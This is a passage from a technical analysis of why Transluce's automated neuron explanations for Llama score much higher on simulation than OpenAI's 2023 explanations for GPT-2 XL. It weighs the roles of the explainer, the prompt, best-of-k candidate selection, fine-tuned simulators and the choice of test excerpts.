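The total gap is 0.40. Suppose one researcher replaces the explainer first, which raises the score from 0.20 to 0.25, and then the simulator, which raises it to 0.60. This researcher attributes 0.05 of the gap (12.5 percent) to the explainer and 0.35 to the simulator. A second researcher replaces the simulator first, which raises the score from 0.20 to 0.35, and then the explainer, which raises it to 0.60. This researcher attributes 0.25 (62.5 percent) to the explainer and 0.15 to the simulator. Both calculate correctly, but they disagree about which change mattered more because they replaced the components in different orders.

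They differ because the two factors interact. In the table, the new explainer adds 0.05 with the old simulator and 0.25 with the new one. Without an interaction, the combined score would be 0.40, the old score plus the separate gains of 0.05 and 0.15, and the order would make no difference. The new explainer could add more with the new simulator if its explanations are more precise but the old simulator cannot use the extra detail, or if the new simulator was trained on explanations in the new explainer's style, as Transluce's was. Interactions can also go the other way. A very good simulator might make reasonable predictions even from a clumsy explanation, so a better explainer would add less.

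One way to get a single answer is to work out each factor's contribution in every possible order and take the average. This is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among the members of a group. For the explainer and the simulator in the table it gives

$$\phi_{\text{explainer}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 - 0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60 - 0.35) = 0.15,$$

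$$\phi_{\text{simulator}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.35 - 0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.60 - 0.25) = 0.25.$$

The explainer's share is 37.5 percent and the simulator's 62.5 percent, and the two contributions add up to the whole gap. For $n$ factors, write $v(A)$ for the average score when the factors in the set $A$ have their new settings and the rest have their old ones. The contribution of factor $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

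where the sum runs over all orders $\pi$ and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of factors that come before $i$ in that order.

The Shapley value gives every order the same weight by convention. A researcher who can only replace the explainer in the old pipeline should expect a gain of 0.05, not the Shapley value of 0.15. Shapley values can also depend on how the factors are divided, for instance whether the explainer and its prompt count as one factor or two.

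The larger obstacle to dividing the gap among its causes is missing data. Four factors (the explainer with its prompt, the simulator, the test excerpts and the subject model), each with two settings, can be changed one at a time in 24 orders and give 16 combinations. The headline averages of OpenAI and Transluce cover two of these combinations. Any estimate of how much each factor contributed has to fill in the other 14 from experiments that changed something similar in a different set-up.

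The percentages that van der Ben and colleagues report are shares of the variation in features' scores across their experiments, not of the gap between two average scores. A new random draw of examples might raise half the scores and lower the other half by the same amount, which would account for much of the variation but none of the gap.

### What each account predicts

The obvious experiment is to swap the subject models, running Transluce's pipeline on GPT-2 XL and OpenAI's on Llama. If the neurons account for the whole gap, GPT-2 XL should still score near 0.15 and Llama should keep its higher score. If the gap comes from better explanations or a different test, GPT-2 XL's score should rise and Llama's should fall.

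The exchange cannot separate those last two causes, because each pipeline uses its own explainer and its own test. Separating them would require scoring OpenAI's published explanations of GPT-2 XL with Transluce's type of simulator and mix of excerpts. The table gives the approximate scores to expect if a single cause explained the whole gap.

| Sole cause of the gap | New pipeline on GPT-2 XL | Old pipeline on Llama | OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL with the new scoring |
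|---|---|---|---|
| Better explanations | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A different test | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Different neurons | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

If several causes contributed, the results would probably fall in between. Suppose the new pipeline scored 0.40 on GPT-2 XL and the old one 0.25 on Llama. Changing the pipeline would add 0.25 on GPT-2 XL and 0.36 on Llama. The average, about 0.31, is two thirds of the gap, and the subject model would account for the remaining third.

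Testing each pipeline on the other's model would be difficult. Transluce trained its simulator on the activations of Llama neurons, so low scores on GPT-2 XL might only mean that the simulator doesn't generalize to that model. Retraining it on GPT-2 neurons would remove that problem, but the retrained simulator would not be the one that produced the 0.61 score. Running OpenAI's pipeline on Llama would again require GPT-4's token probabilities.

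Kopf and colleagues used one pipeline to describe MLP neurons in both GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the descriptions of Llama's neurons scored lower. This is evidence against the idea that Llama's neurons are easier to describe, but it does not rule out that idea for simulation scores, because the pipeline's score does not involve a simulator. Instead, a language model writes ten texts that fit a description, and the score reflects how much more strongly the neuron responds to these than to 1,000 random texts. A description can do well on this test without predicting the neuron's activation at each token.

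## How much the explainer and its prompt matter

The 2023 experiment by Lee and colleagues comes closest to a controlled test of the explainer, because they ran it on GPT-2 XL itself. They kept OpenAI's code and worked examples and changed only the model that writes the explanations and the layout of its prompt. They scored all the results with the same simulator, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

### Five prompts on GPT-2 XL

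The original prompt was OpenAI's list of tokens and activations. The Summary prompt printed each excerpt as ordinary text and added a list of its most strongly activating tokens, those at or above the 90th percentile. The Highlight prompt put square brackets around those tokens in the text instead of listing them. Highlight Summary did both, and AVHS also gave the tokens' activation values.

| Prompt | Average length in tokens | Score with GPT-3.5 as explainer | Score with GPT-4 as explainer |
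|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Summary | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Highlight Summary | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| AVHS | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

The GPT-3.5 scores are averages over 960 random neurons and the GPT-4 scores are averages over 480, spread evenly across the 48 layers. The standard errors are 0.003 to 0.004 for GPT-3.5 and 0.004 to 0.006 for GPT-4.

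GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.025 with the original prompt but had no lead with the Summary prompt. The Summary prompt added 0.029 to GPT-3.5's score but only 0.003 to GPT-4's, which is within the margin of error. A pipeline that already had either the better prompt or the better explainer therefore gained almost nothing from adding the other. Moving from GPT-3.5 with the original prompt to GPT-4 with the Summary prompt raised the score by 0.028. By Shapley value, the prompt accounts for 0.016 of that gain and the explainer for 0.012.

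OpenAI already used GPT-4, so the relevant gain is the 0.003, which is less than 1 percent of the 0.46-point gap between the two studies. Allowing for the margin of error, the true gain could be as high as 0.02, or 4 percent of the gap.

GPT-4 may have gained little because it could find the pattern even in OpenAI's cluttered format, while GPT-3.5 needed a cleaner one. But factors other than the explainer may also have limited the scores. A better explanation will not raise the score if the simulator can't use the added precision or if the neuron has no simple function.

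Human ratings help here because people don't share the simulator's weaknesses. Five of the authors rated explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them, giving 240 ratings for each combination of prompt and explainer. GPT-3.5's average rating rose from 3.49 with the original prompt to 4.31 with the Summary prompt, while GPT-4's went from 4.37 to 4.40. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the raters chose the Summary prompt's as the best of the five 32.5 percent of the time, against 14 percent for the original prompt's. With GPT-4, the two prompts tied at 20 percent.

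People also saw little difference between GPT-4's explanations, but they rated explanations only for neurons that OpenAI's pipeline had explained with a score above 0.35, more than twice its average. GPT-4's explanations of those neurons were already rated near the top of the scale, and we can't tell from the ratings whether a better prompt would help with the many neurons that scored near zero.

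Lee and colleagues also tested the prompts on OpenAI's 19 neuron puzzles, which have known answers. They used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to measure how close each explanation came to the answer. The Summary prompt raised the similarity from 0.842 to 0.850 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.856 to 0.866 for GPT-4. GPT-4 gained at least as much as GPT-3.5 on this test, but with so few puzzles the differences are on the edge of statistical significance.

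On neurons with a published score above 0.35, GPT-3.5's explanations scored higher than GPT-4's (0.293 versus 0.225 with the Summary prompt), which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4 simply being the better explainer. The two models explained different random samples of neurons, but the difference is about ten standard errors, too large to come from sampling alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the simulator, may work better with explanations worded by a model from its own family. If so, the scores partly reflect how well the explainer and simulator match, as well as how good the explanations are.

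Scores for individual neurons also varied widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. In an example from Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 used the original prompt to explain neuron 674 in layer 42 as "phrases implying successful achievement or performance", which the raters gave 4.6. With the Summary prompt, it wrote that the neuron responds to conversational phrases and idioms, which they gave 2.6. For neuron 541 in layer 5, GPT-4's explanations from four of the prompts were about the letters "amy", mostly at the ends of words. With the Highlight prompt, its explanation was "adjectives related to texture", perhaps because of words like "creamy". No prompt was reliably the best, so a researcher who could pick the best of the five explanations for each neuron would do better than with any single prompt.

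### The same questions on Llama

Choi and colleagues ran similar tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using GPT-4o-mini before any fine-tuning as the explainer. Across 2,000 random neurons, OpenAI's format of tokens and activations gave lower average scores than running text with brackets. This comparison was somewhat biased toward the bracketed format, because the simulator had been fine-tuned on explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote from bracketed text. So the team repeated the comparison on 100 neurons using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the simulator, prompted but not fine-tuned, and the bracketed format scored higher again.

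GPT-4o-mini is a small model, so this agrees with what Lee and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show that brackets would have helped GPT-4 in 2023. It is also unclear whether Transluce had the more capable explainer to begin with, because it used a cheap model where OpenAI had used its largest model of 2023.

Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered the scores, whether Choi and colleagues kept the best of many candidate explanations or generated only one. They suspect that extra examples make the candidates more alike, so the best one stands out less, but they concede that this can't explain the drop with a single candidate.

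Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps before it answers, also lowered the scores. Choi and colleagues again suspect that a loss of variety was the cause. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had reported a different problem in July 2024 in its work on sparse autoencoder features. When its explainer, Llama 3 70B, reasoned in steps or received extra information, it tended to overthink and wrote vaguer explanations.

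EleutherAI later tested several of these prompt settings in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, mainly using two scoring methods that need less compute than simulation. In *detection*, a model is given an explanation and predicts which of several passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether those tokens activate the feature. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on both.

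Most of the settings hardly affected the score. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports a median fuzzing score of 0.76 with and without chain-of-thought. Leaving the activation values out of the prompt lowered it to 0.75. The score was 0.73 when the explainer saw 10 excerpts, 0.74 with 20, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. Transluce's move from 5 excerpts to between 10 and 20 may therefore have helped slightly, but these are scores for features on a different test, so they can't be converted into simulation scores.

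The best excerpts to show the explainer depend on how its explanations are tested. EleutherAI got better fuzzing scores with excerpts from the whole range of a feature's activations (0.77) than with only the strongest ones (0.73). OpenAI had found the reverse, but half of its test excerpts were a neuron's strongest, while EleutherAI tested on activating passages from the whole range. Both groups did best when the explainer read the same kind of text that its explanations were later tested on. Transluce also matched the two, taking the explainer's excerpts and four fifths of its test excerpts from those with the strongest activations.

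### Why the best of many candidates scores higher

None of these changes to the prompt helped Transluce as much as writing many candidate explanations and keeping the best. The five candidates for neuron 8883 in layer 31, which scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08, show how this raises a score. If the explainer had produced only some of these five, chosen at random, Transluce might have missed the one that scored 0.86.

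| Number of candidates | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.86 |

With two candidates, for instance, there are ten possible pairs. The explanation that scored 0.86 is in four of them, and the higher score in each pair averages 0.45 across all ten. The score rises from the first row to the last because a larger draw is more likely to include the one explanation that was much better than the others, not because the explainer writes better ones.

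Transluce's chosen neuron suits the method unusually well, because it responds to similar word fragments in several languages and scripts. An explainer will miss this pattern if it looks for a shared topic in the excerpts, but will find it if it happens to look at the spelling. If all five candidates had scored 0.25, generating five would have gained nothing. The method works only if the candidates vary and the explainer can produce at least one good explanation, which may not be possible for a neuron that responds to ten unrelated things.

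To see how the gain grows with the number of candidates, Choi and colleagues averaged the best score over 2,000 random neurons, in both directions, for up to 50 candidates each. The averages followed a power law that levels off at a ceiling. Such a curve has the form

$$S(k) = S_\infty - a\,k^{-b},$$

where $S(k)$ is the average score of the best of $k$ candidates, $S_\infty$ is the ceiling, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of $k$ reduces the distance to the ceiling by the same factor, $2^{-b}$. If $b$ were 0.5, for example, four candidates would halve the distance that remained with one, and it would take sixteen to halve it again. The team fitted the curve to the scores for up to 25 candidates, and it correctly predicted the scores for 26 to 50.

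The first few extra candidates brought the largest gains. This also explains how Transluce's human annotator nearly matched the explainer with only about three attempts per neuron.

### Better writing or better selection

Best-of-k sampling improves the published explanations without improving the explainer. For neuron 8883, selection accounts for 0.61 of the best candidate's 0.86 points. A better explainer would instead raise the typical candidate's score. This distinction matters for the gap between the studies because OpenAI's scores reflect something close to GPT-4's typical explanation, apart from any revisions, while Transluce's reflect the best of 25.

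The explanation selected for its high score may be the most accurate, as seems to be the case for neuron 8883, or it may have scored well by chance on the excerpts used. If 25 candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best will score about 0.04 above the average. Transluce saw scores drop by about that much on fresh excerpts. The 0.61 average comes from fresh excerpts, so this kind of luck does not affect it.

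Scoring explanations on fresh excerpts does not remove the simulator's bias. If the simulator tends to produce higher scores for lists of word fragments, for example, the best of 25 candidates will often be such a list, and it will score well on any excerpts. But Transluce's explanations also scored higher than the human annotator's with the prompted simulator, 0.38 to 0.34, so their advantage did not come only from the bias of one simulator.

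Distillation trains the explainer on its own best candidates, so it gets some of the gain from selection by learning to write better explanations. With 50 candidates, the distilled explainer matched the original with about 150, but going from 50 to 150 candidates adds little to the score. The fitted ceiling was also higher for the distilled explainer, which suggests that it finds some explanations the original would be very unlikely to produce. The team tested the distilled explainers on neurons outside their training data, so memorisation does not explain their scores.

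### Larger explainers

In EleutherAI's results, scores rise slowly with the explainer's size, as Atkinson and Feucht describe in OpenAI's experiments. The table gives median scores for explanations that three models and a person wrote for features in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. The simulation scores and human explanations cover 100 features.

| Explanations written by | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
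|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| A person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Nobody (random explanations) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

An explainer almost nine times as large raised the simulation score by 0.03, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models available, raised it by another 0.01. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* notes that Claude might have done better if EleutherAI had tuned the prompt for it, as it had for Llama. Even so, closing a gap of 0.46 would take several gains of this size.

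In EleutherAI's comparison, the person scored higher on simulation than any of the models, as the contractors had in OpenAI's study. EleutherAI's pipeline asks for one explanation per feature and does not choose among candidates. Transluce's explainer, which did choose, outscored its human annotator. This is weak evidence that selection gave Transluce's explainer its advantage, because the people, features and tests all differed.

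### Explainers trained for the task

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took training further than Transluce did in 2024. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, their explainer describes a feature from its direction instead of from excerpts. They insert the direction, as a list of numbers, into the explainer's input in place of a word and ask what the direction responds to. They train the explainer to answer with a known explanation of the feature from Neuronpedia, a public database.

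Several of the authors work at Transluce, and they scored the results with a method that follows Choi and colleagues. Transluce has published the simulator, another fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The subject model was Llama-3.1-8B. The simulation scores below are averages over 1,550 features not in the training data.

| Source of the explanation | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 0.451 |
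| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, inputs aligned beforehand | 0.452 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, inputs not aligned | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.406 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five attempts | 0.364 |
| The existing Neuronpedia explanations | 0.433 |

After training, Llama-3.1-8B scored almost 0.09 higher than the untrained version, even though the untrained version had five attempts at each feature. Using the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the explainer did not improve the score further. Llama-3.1-70B represents text in longer lists of numbers than the 8B model, so the team had to translate each direction before giving it to the larger model. The larger model matched the smaller one only after they had fitted this translation separately, on pairs of activations from the two models. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better the more its own activations resemble those of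 the subject model, and that this resemblance can matter more than the explainer's general ability.

That conclusion may not apply to the explainers of OpenAI and Transluce, which are large models that read ordinary text excerpts and never receive the direction itself, so they have nothing to translate. The trained explainer's small margin over the explanations it learned from, 0.451 against 0.433, carries over better. Li and colleagues attribute this margin to noise in the Neuronpedia explanations, because the explainer learns what similar features have in common and does not reproduce every mistake. Such training makes explanations much cheaper to produce and slightly better.

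It also requires little data. With 1,024 features per layer, 0.8 percent of the full training set, Llama-3.1-8B reached 80 percent of its final simulation score, while Qwen3-8B, from a different developer, reached only 24 percent of its own. Transluce's 2,000 neurons were therefore not unreasonably few for distillation, although its explainer had a different task.

Learning from good explanations has limits, according to *SAEExplainer* (2026). It first trained an explainer to imitate existing explanations of features in Llama-3.1-8B, then applied two rounds of direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to train a model to favour the better one. The better explanation in each pair was the one that scored higher against the feature's real activations. The explainer trained only by imitation came last in the comparison on all three measures, and the second round improved on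 the first. Transluce's distillation also relied on imitation, though only of the best candidates, so its explainer could probably have scored higher with preference training.

*SAGE* (2025) bases its whole method on OpenAI's idea of testing an explanation on counterexamples. An AI agent proposes several explanations of a feature, tests them on the model and refines them over several turns. The argument for this is that an explainer that writes its answer in one pass gets no feedback on whether it is right, and tends to miss features with more than one meaning.

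### Best-of-k on GPT-2 XL

All the evidence on selection and distillation comes from Llama neurons, and the later work on training used sparse autoencoder features. Nobody seems to have published a test of best-of-k sampling on GPT-2 XL neurons. This is the most important missing measurement for estimating how much of the gap is due to the explainer, because changing the prompt and the explainer model had so little effect on those neurons' scores.

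Lee and colleagues had five explanations for each neuron, one per prompt, and scored them all, but they averaged each prompt's scores across neurons. Taking the highest score for each neuron instead would have given a best-of-five result from the same data.

A larger test would not have cost much either. Scoring five explanations for each of 1,000 neurons with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost about $80, or 1.6 cents per explanation. At that price, scoring 25 candidate explanations for each of 1,000 neurons would cost about $400, and writing them with GPT-3.5 would cost less than $15.

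If the average rose from 0.12 to, say, 0.30, selection would be a major cause of the gap. If it stayed below 0.20, most of Transluce's advantage would have to come from the simulator, the test excerpts or the neurons. Applying the Llama curve to GPT-2 XL would mean assuming that GPT-2 XL's neurons have equally good explanations, and OpenAI suspected that many of them do not.

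## How much the simulator matters

Changing the simulator moved Transluce's average score by more than 0.2, even though the explanations were identical. By comparison, the scores of GPT-2 XL's neurons moved by a few hundredths at most when the explainer or its prompt changed.

### Rescoring Transluce's explanations

After comparing their explainer with a human annotator, Choi and colleagues rescored both sets of explanations with a different simulator. They replaced their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is almost nine times as large but was not trained for the task. They prompted it and computed its predictions as OpenAI had with GPT-4. Both rounds used the same 100 neurons.

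| | Fine-tuned simulator | Prompted simulator | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated explanations | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Human explanations | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.21 |

Going back to a prompted simulator removes about half of the 0.46-point gap between the two studies (0.23 points). The other half, from 0.15 to 0.38, comes from all the remaining differences combined, including the explainer, the 25 candidates, the test excerpts and Llama's neurons.

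Transluce swapped in a fine-tuned simulator when the rest of its new pipeline was already in place, and this added 0.23. The same change could add much less to OpenAI's pipeline.

A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 neurons. Chen's recomputed average for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons has a standard error of 0.010, and the standard error for 100 neurons that varied as much would be about 0.02.

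A bigger concern is that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is standing in for GPT-4, and the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Transluce did not try other instructions or worked examples for it, whereas Bills and colleagues say in their credits that OpenAI's prompt came out of many experiments. That prompt therefore probably suited GPT-4 better than Transluce's suited Llama. The explanations were also the ones that the fine-tuned simulator had scored highest among the 25 candidates. Selecting them by the prompted simulator's scores would have produced some that it could use better. GPT-4 may also have been a stronger simulator than Llama. For these reasons, 0.23 is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of what OpenAI would have gained from using Transluce's simulator on these explanations.

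### Rescoring GPT-4's explanations

Chen did the reverse experiment on OpenAI's data, replacing only the simulator and keeping the test excerpts and GPT-4's explanations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. Chen did not have to rerun GPT-4, because OpenAI's files contain its predictions for every token.

One replacement was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Transluce had fine-tuned this model, but Chen only prompted it, using OpenAI's instructions and worked examples. Another was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. For each token, Jev chose among ten levels, from "nothing to do with the description" to the strongest possible instance of it. Chen also tried two open models of the same type, both called Laya.

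| Simulator | Average score on 400 neurons |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, predictions published in 2023 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted | 0.125 |
| Laya, multilingual version | 0.012 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.000 |
| Jev, given other neurons' explanations | 0.017 |

The last row is a control in which the explanations were shuffled. Jev's score fell almost to zero with shuffled explanations, so nearly all of its 0.197 depended on having the right ones. The Laya models scored no better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones, so a researcher who had used only Laya would have concluded that GPT-4's explanations were worthless.

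Jev beat GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons, and the average lead of 0.037 is about six times its standard error. Most of that lead came from telling active excerpts apart from inactive ones, not from finding the right tokens within an excerpt. Jev had no lead by rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations. Jev's makers have not disclosed its training data, so it may have included OpenAI's files, which have been public since 2023.

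Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored lower than GPT-4 on average but higher on 182 neurons, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant in Chen's test (p = 0.08). Llama's score is close to the 0.121 that Lee and colleagues got with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator, on explanations that GPT-4 had written from OpenAI's prompt.

These scores allow a rough check on the stand-in for GPT-4. On the same explanations, GPT-4 scored about 1.28 times as high as the prompted 8-billion-parameter Llama. If the 70-billion-parameter version simulates no better than the small one (a pessimistic assumption) and the ratio carries over to Llama's neurons, Transluce's explanations would have scored about 0.49 with GPT-4 as the simulator, instead of 0.38. Fine-tuning would then account for 0.12 of the gap, or roughly a quarter instead of half.

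The best simulator raised the score of OpenAI's explanations by 0.037, only 8 percent of the gap to 0.61. A simulator fine-tuned on GPT-2 XL's neurons might raise it more. Nobody seems to have published one, although OpenAI's files contain the explanations, excerpts and activations needed to train it.

A better simulator may also raise scores less in OpenAI's data, because following an explanation more closely gains almost nothing if the explanation has little to do with the neuron. Two simulators should then differ more on units with good explanations, and Chen's results fit this. On the GPT-2 XL neurons, Jev scored 0.072 higher than the prompted Llama. Both did better on 49 sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 small, tested on ordinary web text, where Jev scored 0.331 and Llama 0.194, a difference of 0.137. The ratio of their scores hardly changed, at about 1.6 for the neurons and 1.7 for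 the features. Transluce's two simulators also differ by a factor of 1.6.

If a fine-tuned simulator also multiplied OpenAI's average score by 1.6, the score would rise from 0.15 to 0.24. That gain of 0.09 is a fifth of the gap, compared with half when the simulator changes last. Averaging the gains from the two orders gives 0.16, or about a third of the gap, which is the simulator's Shapley value if everything else counts as a single factor. With the pessimistic assumption about Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the same calculation gives just under a fifth. Both estimates are rough because they depend on a ratio from a handful of experiments on different models.

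### What fine-tuning teaches a simulator

Transluce's simulator could score higher because it follows explanations more accurately, or because it has learned things about neurons and excerpts that help it predict activations regardless of the explanation. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to accuracy, which is plausible because predicting a number for every token is an unusual task for a language model. EleutherAI similarly describes detection, where the model only judges whole passages, as easier and closer to what models have seen in training.

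A simulator can become more accurate by learning how neurons usually behave. Take the sentence "They tiptoed out and scampered off", and suppose the tokenizer splits the two verbs into "tip" and "toed", and "scam" and "pered". This gives eight tokens. An invented neuron responds to verbs for moving on foot, but only on the last piece of each verb, once the model has read the whole word. Its activation is 10 at "toed" and "pered" and 0 elsewhere. A prompted simulator with the correct explanation might predict 10 for all four pieces. The correlation is then

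$$r = \frac{100}{\sqrt{150 \times 200}} \approx 0.58.$$

A simulator trained on thousands of neurons to predict the response at the end of a word would match the activations perfectly and score 1. The higher score is fairer because the explanation was correct and has not changed. This training would not have helped if the explanation had given the wrong words.

Fine-tuning also avoids a tokenization problem. Llama's tokenizer splits some characters into several tokens, which turn into meaningless symbols when shown separately. Choi and colleagues note that this causes trouble for prompted simulators, which are given the text one token per line, but not for their fine-tuned one.

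A simulator can also learn things that would raise the score of even a wrong explanation. All of Transluce's excerpts start with the same 30-token header, and because activations in Llama depend only on the current and earlier tokens, a neuron's activations on the header are the same every time. A fine-tuned simulator could learn neurons' typical activations there. A prompted simulator, given an explanation about dates, might predict activity at the header's date in every excerpt. Transluce calculates the correlation over all positions in its excerpts, which would include the header, almost a third of a full-length excerpt.

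Chen measured how well a trained model can score by using such regularities. The model was a small text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, trained to predict which tokens activate a sparse autoencoder feature of GPT-2 small. It learned from the excerpts and explanations of 360 features and scored 0.526 on 100 others. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, which is 83 percent of the score with them.

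It could do this because most of Neuronpedia's excerpts are 17 tokens long and cut around the feature's strongest activation, which falls on the middle token in 91 percent of the activating excerpts. A model can learn to predict the strongest activation there without knowing anything about the feature. When Chen tested the version trained with explanations on excerpts cut at random points, its score fell to 0.193.

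This version kept only 31 percent of its score when its explanations were shuffled, so it was using them, even though the 83 percent shows that it could have learned to do nearly as well without them. The 31 percent may understate how well it could do from the excerpts alone, because another feature's explanation can point it to the wrong tokens.

Transluce's excerpts have no such bias towards the middle, because the web passages start at random points and the chat excerpts start at the beginning of a conversation. The strongest activation can therefore come anywhere after the header. Chen's experiment is a reason to check fine-tuned simulators for this kind of learning, but it is not evidence that Transluce's simulator relies on it.

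Choi and colleagues do not report the natural check, a shuffled-explanation control in which each neuron is scored with another neuron's explanation. At less than a second of processor time per neuron, this would take under two minutes for 100 neurons. The simulator is public, so anyone could still run it.

Without that control, the best evidence that the simulator uses the explanation is the variation in scores between candidates for the same neuron. The five candidates for neuron 8883 in layer 31 scored between 0.01 and 0.86 on the same excerpts. A simulator that ignored the explanation would have produced the same score for all five. The candidate about official documentation scored 0.01, so for this neuron, whatever information the simulator had about headers and typical activations added almost nothing to the score by itself.

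Transluce picked that neuron as an example, but the averages over 2,000 random neurons also show that the score depends on the explanation. Otherwise, they could not have kept rising as Transluce drew more candidates. The averages don't measure what a completely wrong explanation would score on a typical neuron. If it scored 0.15, for example, part of the difference between the fine-tuned and the prompted simulator would have nothing to do with explanations. Jev's 0.017 can't substitute for that measurement, because it comes from a different simulator and from GPT-2 XL's neurons.

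### Separate models for explaining and simulating

Shuffling the explanations would not reveal every problem. A simulator that had learned the links between wording and activations that Choi and colleagues warn of might give high scores to explanations that people understand less well. It would still do badly with shuffled explanations, as a simulator without this flaw would, because its predictions depend on the wording.

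*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) argues that the explainer and the simulator should be different models. If one model does both jobs, it can describe a neuron in a code that only it can decode, or with a concept it misapplies, and still get a high score. Suppose a neuron responds to raccoons, and the explainer wrongly classifies raccoons as marsupials. It writes "marsupials", and a simulator that makes the same mistake correctly predicts activity at every raccoon, but a person reading the explanation would expect the neuron to respond to kangaroos.

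Oikarinen and Weng study image-recognition networks. They use one version of SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to explain neurons and a different version to simulate them, though models from one family may still share some errors. Oikarinen and Weng also want the simulator to make the predictions a person would make. To bring it closer to this, they use labelled photographs to adjust its output to match the probability that a concept is present.

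OpenAI's study is open to this objection because GPT-4 both wrote the explanations and simulated neurons from them. Atkinson and Feucht call the worry "steganography", which means hiding a message inside another text. OpenAI's own check with human raters and Chen's rescoring are both evidence against a large effect. In Chen's rescoring, Jev gave GPT-4's explanations higher scores than GPT-4 did, although it had no part in writing them.

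Transluce's explainer and simulator started out as models from different companies, but they were not trained independently. Transluce trained the simulator on explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, and the final explainer on explanations selected using the simulator. It then used the simulator both to choose among the explainer's 25 candidates and to produce the score of 0.61. A bias toward odd wording could have grown stronger at each step.

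The human annotator's explanations provide a test of whether the fine-tuned simulator shared a code with the explainer, because they were not part of any training data. If it did, switching to the prompted simulator should have lowered scores much more for the automated explanations than for the human ones. The average fell by 0.23 for the automated explanations and 0.21 for the human ones, a 38 percent drop in both cases. The automated explanations' lead shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, and they scored higher on 65 of the 100 neurons instead of 75. A shared code therefore seems to explain only about 0.02 of the 0.23. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the annotator received the fine-tuned simulator's scores for about 300 attempts and may have learned what kind of wording scores well.

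The rest of the drop affected human and automated explanations alike. Greater accuracy and learned regularities would each have that effect. Choi and colleagues also found that, with either simulator, neurons with low-scoring human explanations tended to have low-scoring automated ones. They take this as a good sign, but not a guarantee, that the simulator and people agree on which neurons are hard. Learned regularities could produce the same pattern, because they would raise or lower both of a neuron's scores together.

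They propose asking people to predict activations from an explanation, then training the simulator on those predictions. Where people predict Llama's real activations less accurately than the current simulator does, the new one would too, so its scores would probably be lower. But those scores would come closer to measuring what a person can learn from the explanation.

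## How much the choice of test excerpts matters

The same explanation, tested with the same simulator, can score differently on different text. For example, OpenAI's average scores were lower on random excerpts alone than on a mixture of random and strongly activating excerpts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines evaluation as a function of the explanation, the test dataset, and the network that contains the neuron. It also points out that researchers have not agreed on which function to use.

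### The two test sets

OpenAI and Transluce both tested an explanation on a neuron's strongest excerpts plus five random ones, but Transluce looked for the strongest ones in a much larger pool. It split its data into three parts, each with as many web passages as conversations. It had a million conversations, so each part should hold about 667,000 excerpts, eleven times as many as OpenAI's whole pool.

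| | OpenAI | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts in the pool | 60,000 | about 667,000 |
| Length of an excerpt | 64 tokens | up to 65 tokens, after a fixed header of 30 |
| Top excerpts in the test | 5 | 20 |
| Top excerpts as a share of the pool | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Random excerpts in the test | 5 | 5 |

Transluce's top 20 excerpts are a smaller fraction of their pool than OpenAI's top five, so they can be more alike. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on legal citations, which appear in one excerpt in 20,000, and 8 on recipes, which appear in one in 2,000. A pool of 60,000 excerpts then contains three with citations, so the top five are those three and two with recipes. A pool of 667,000 contains about 33 with citations, which fill the top 20.

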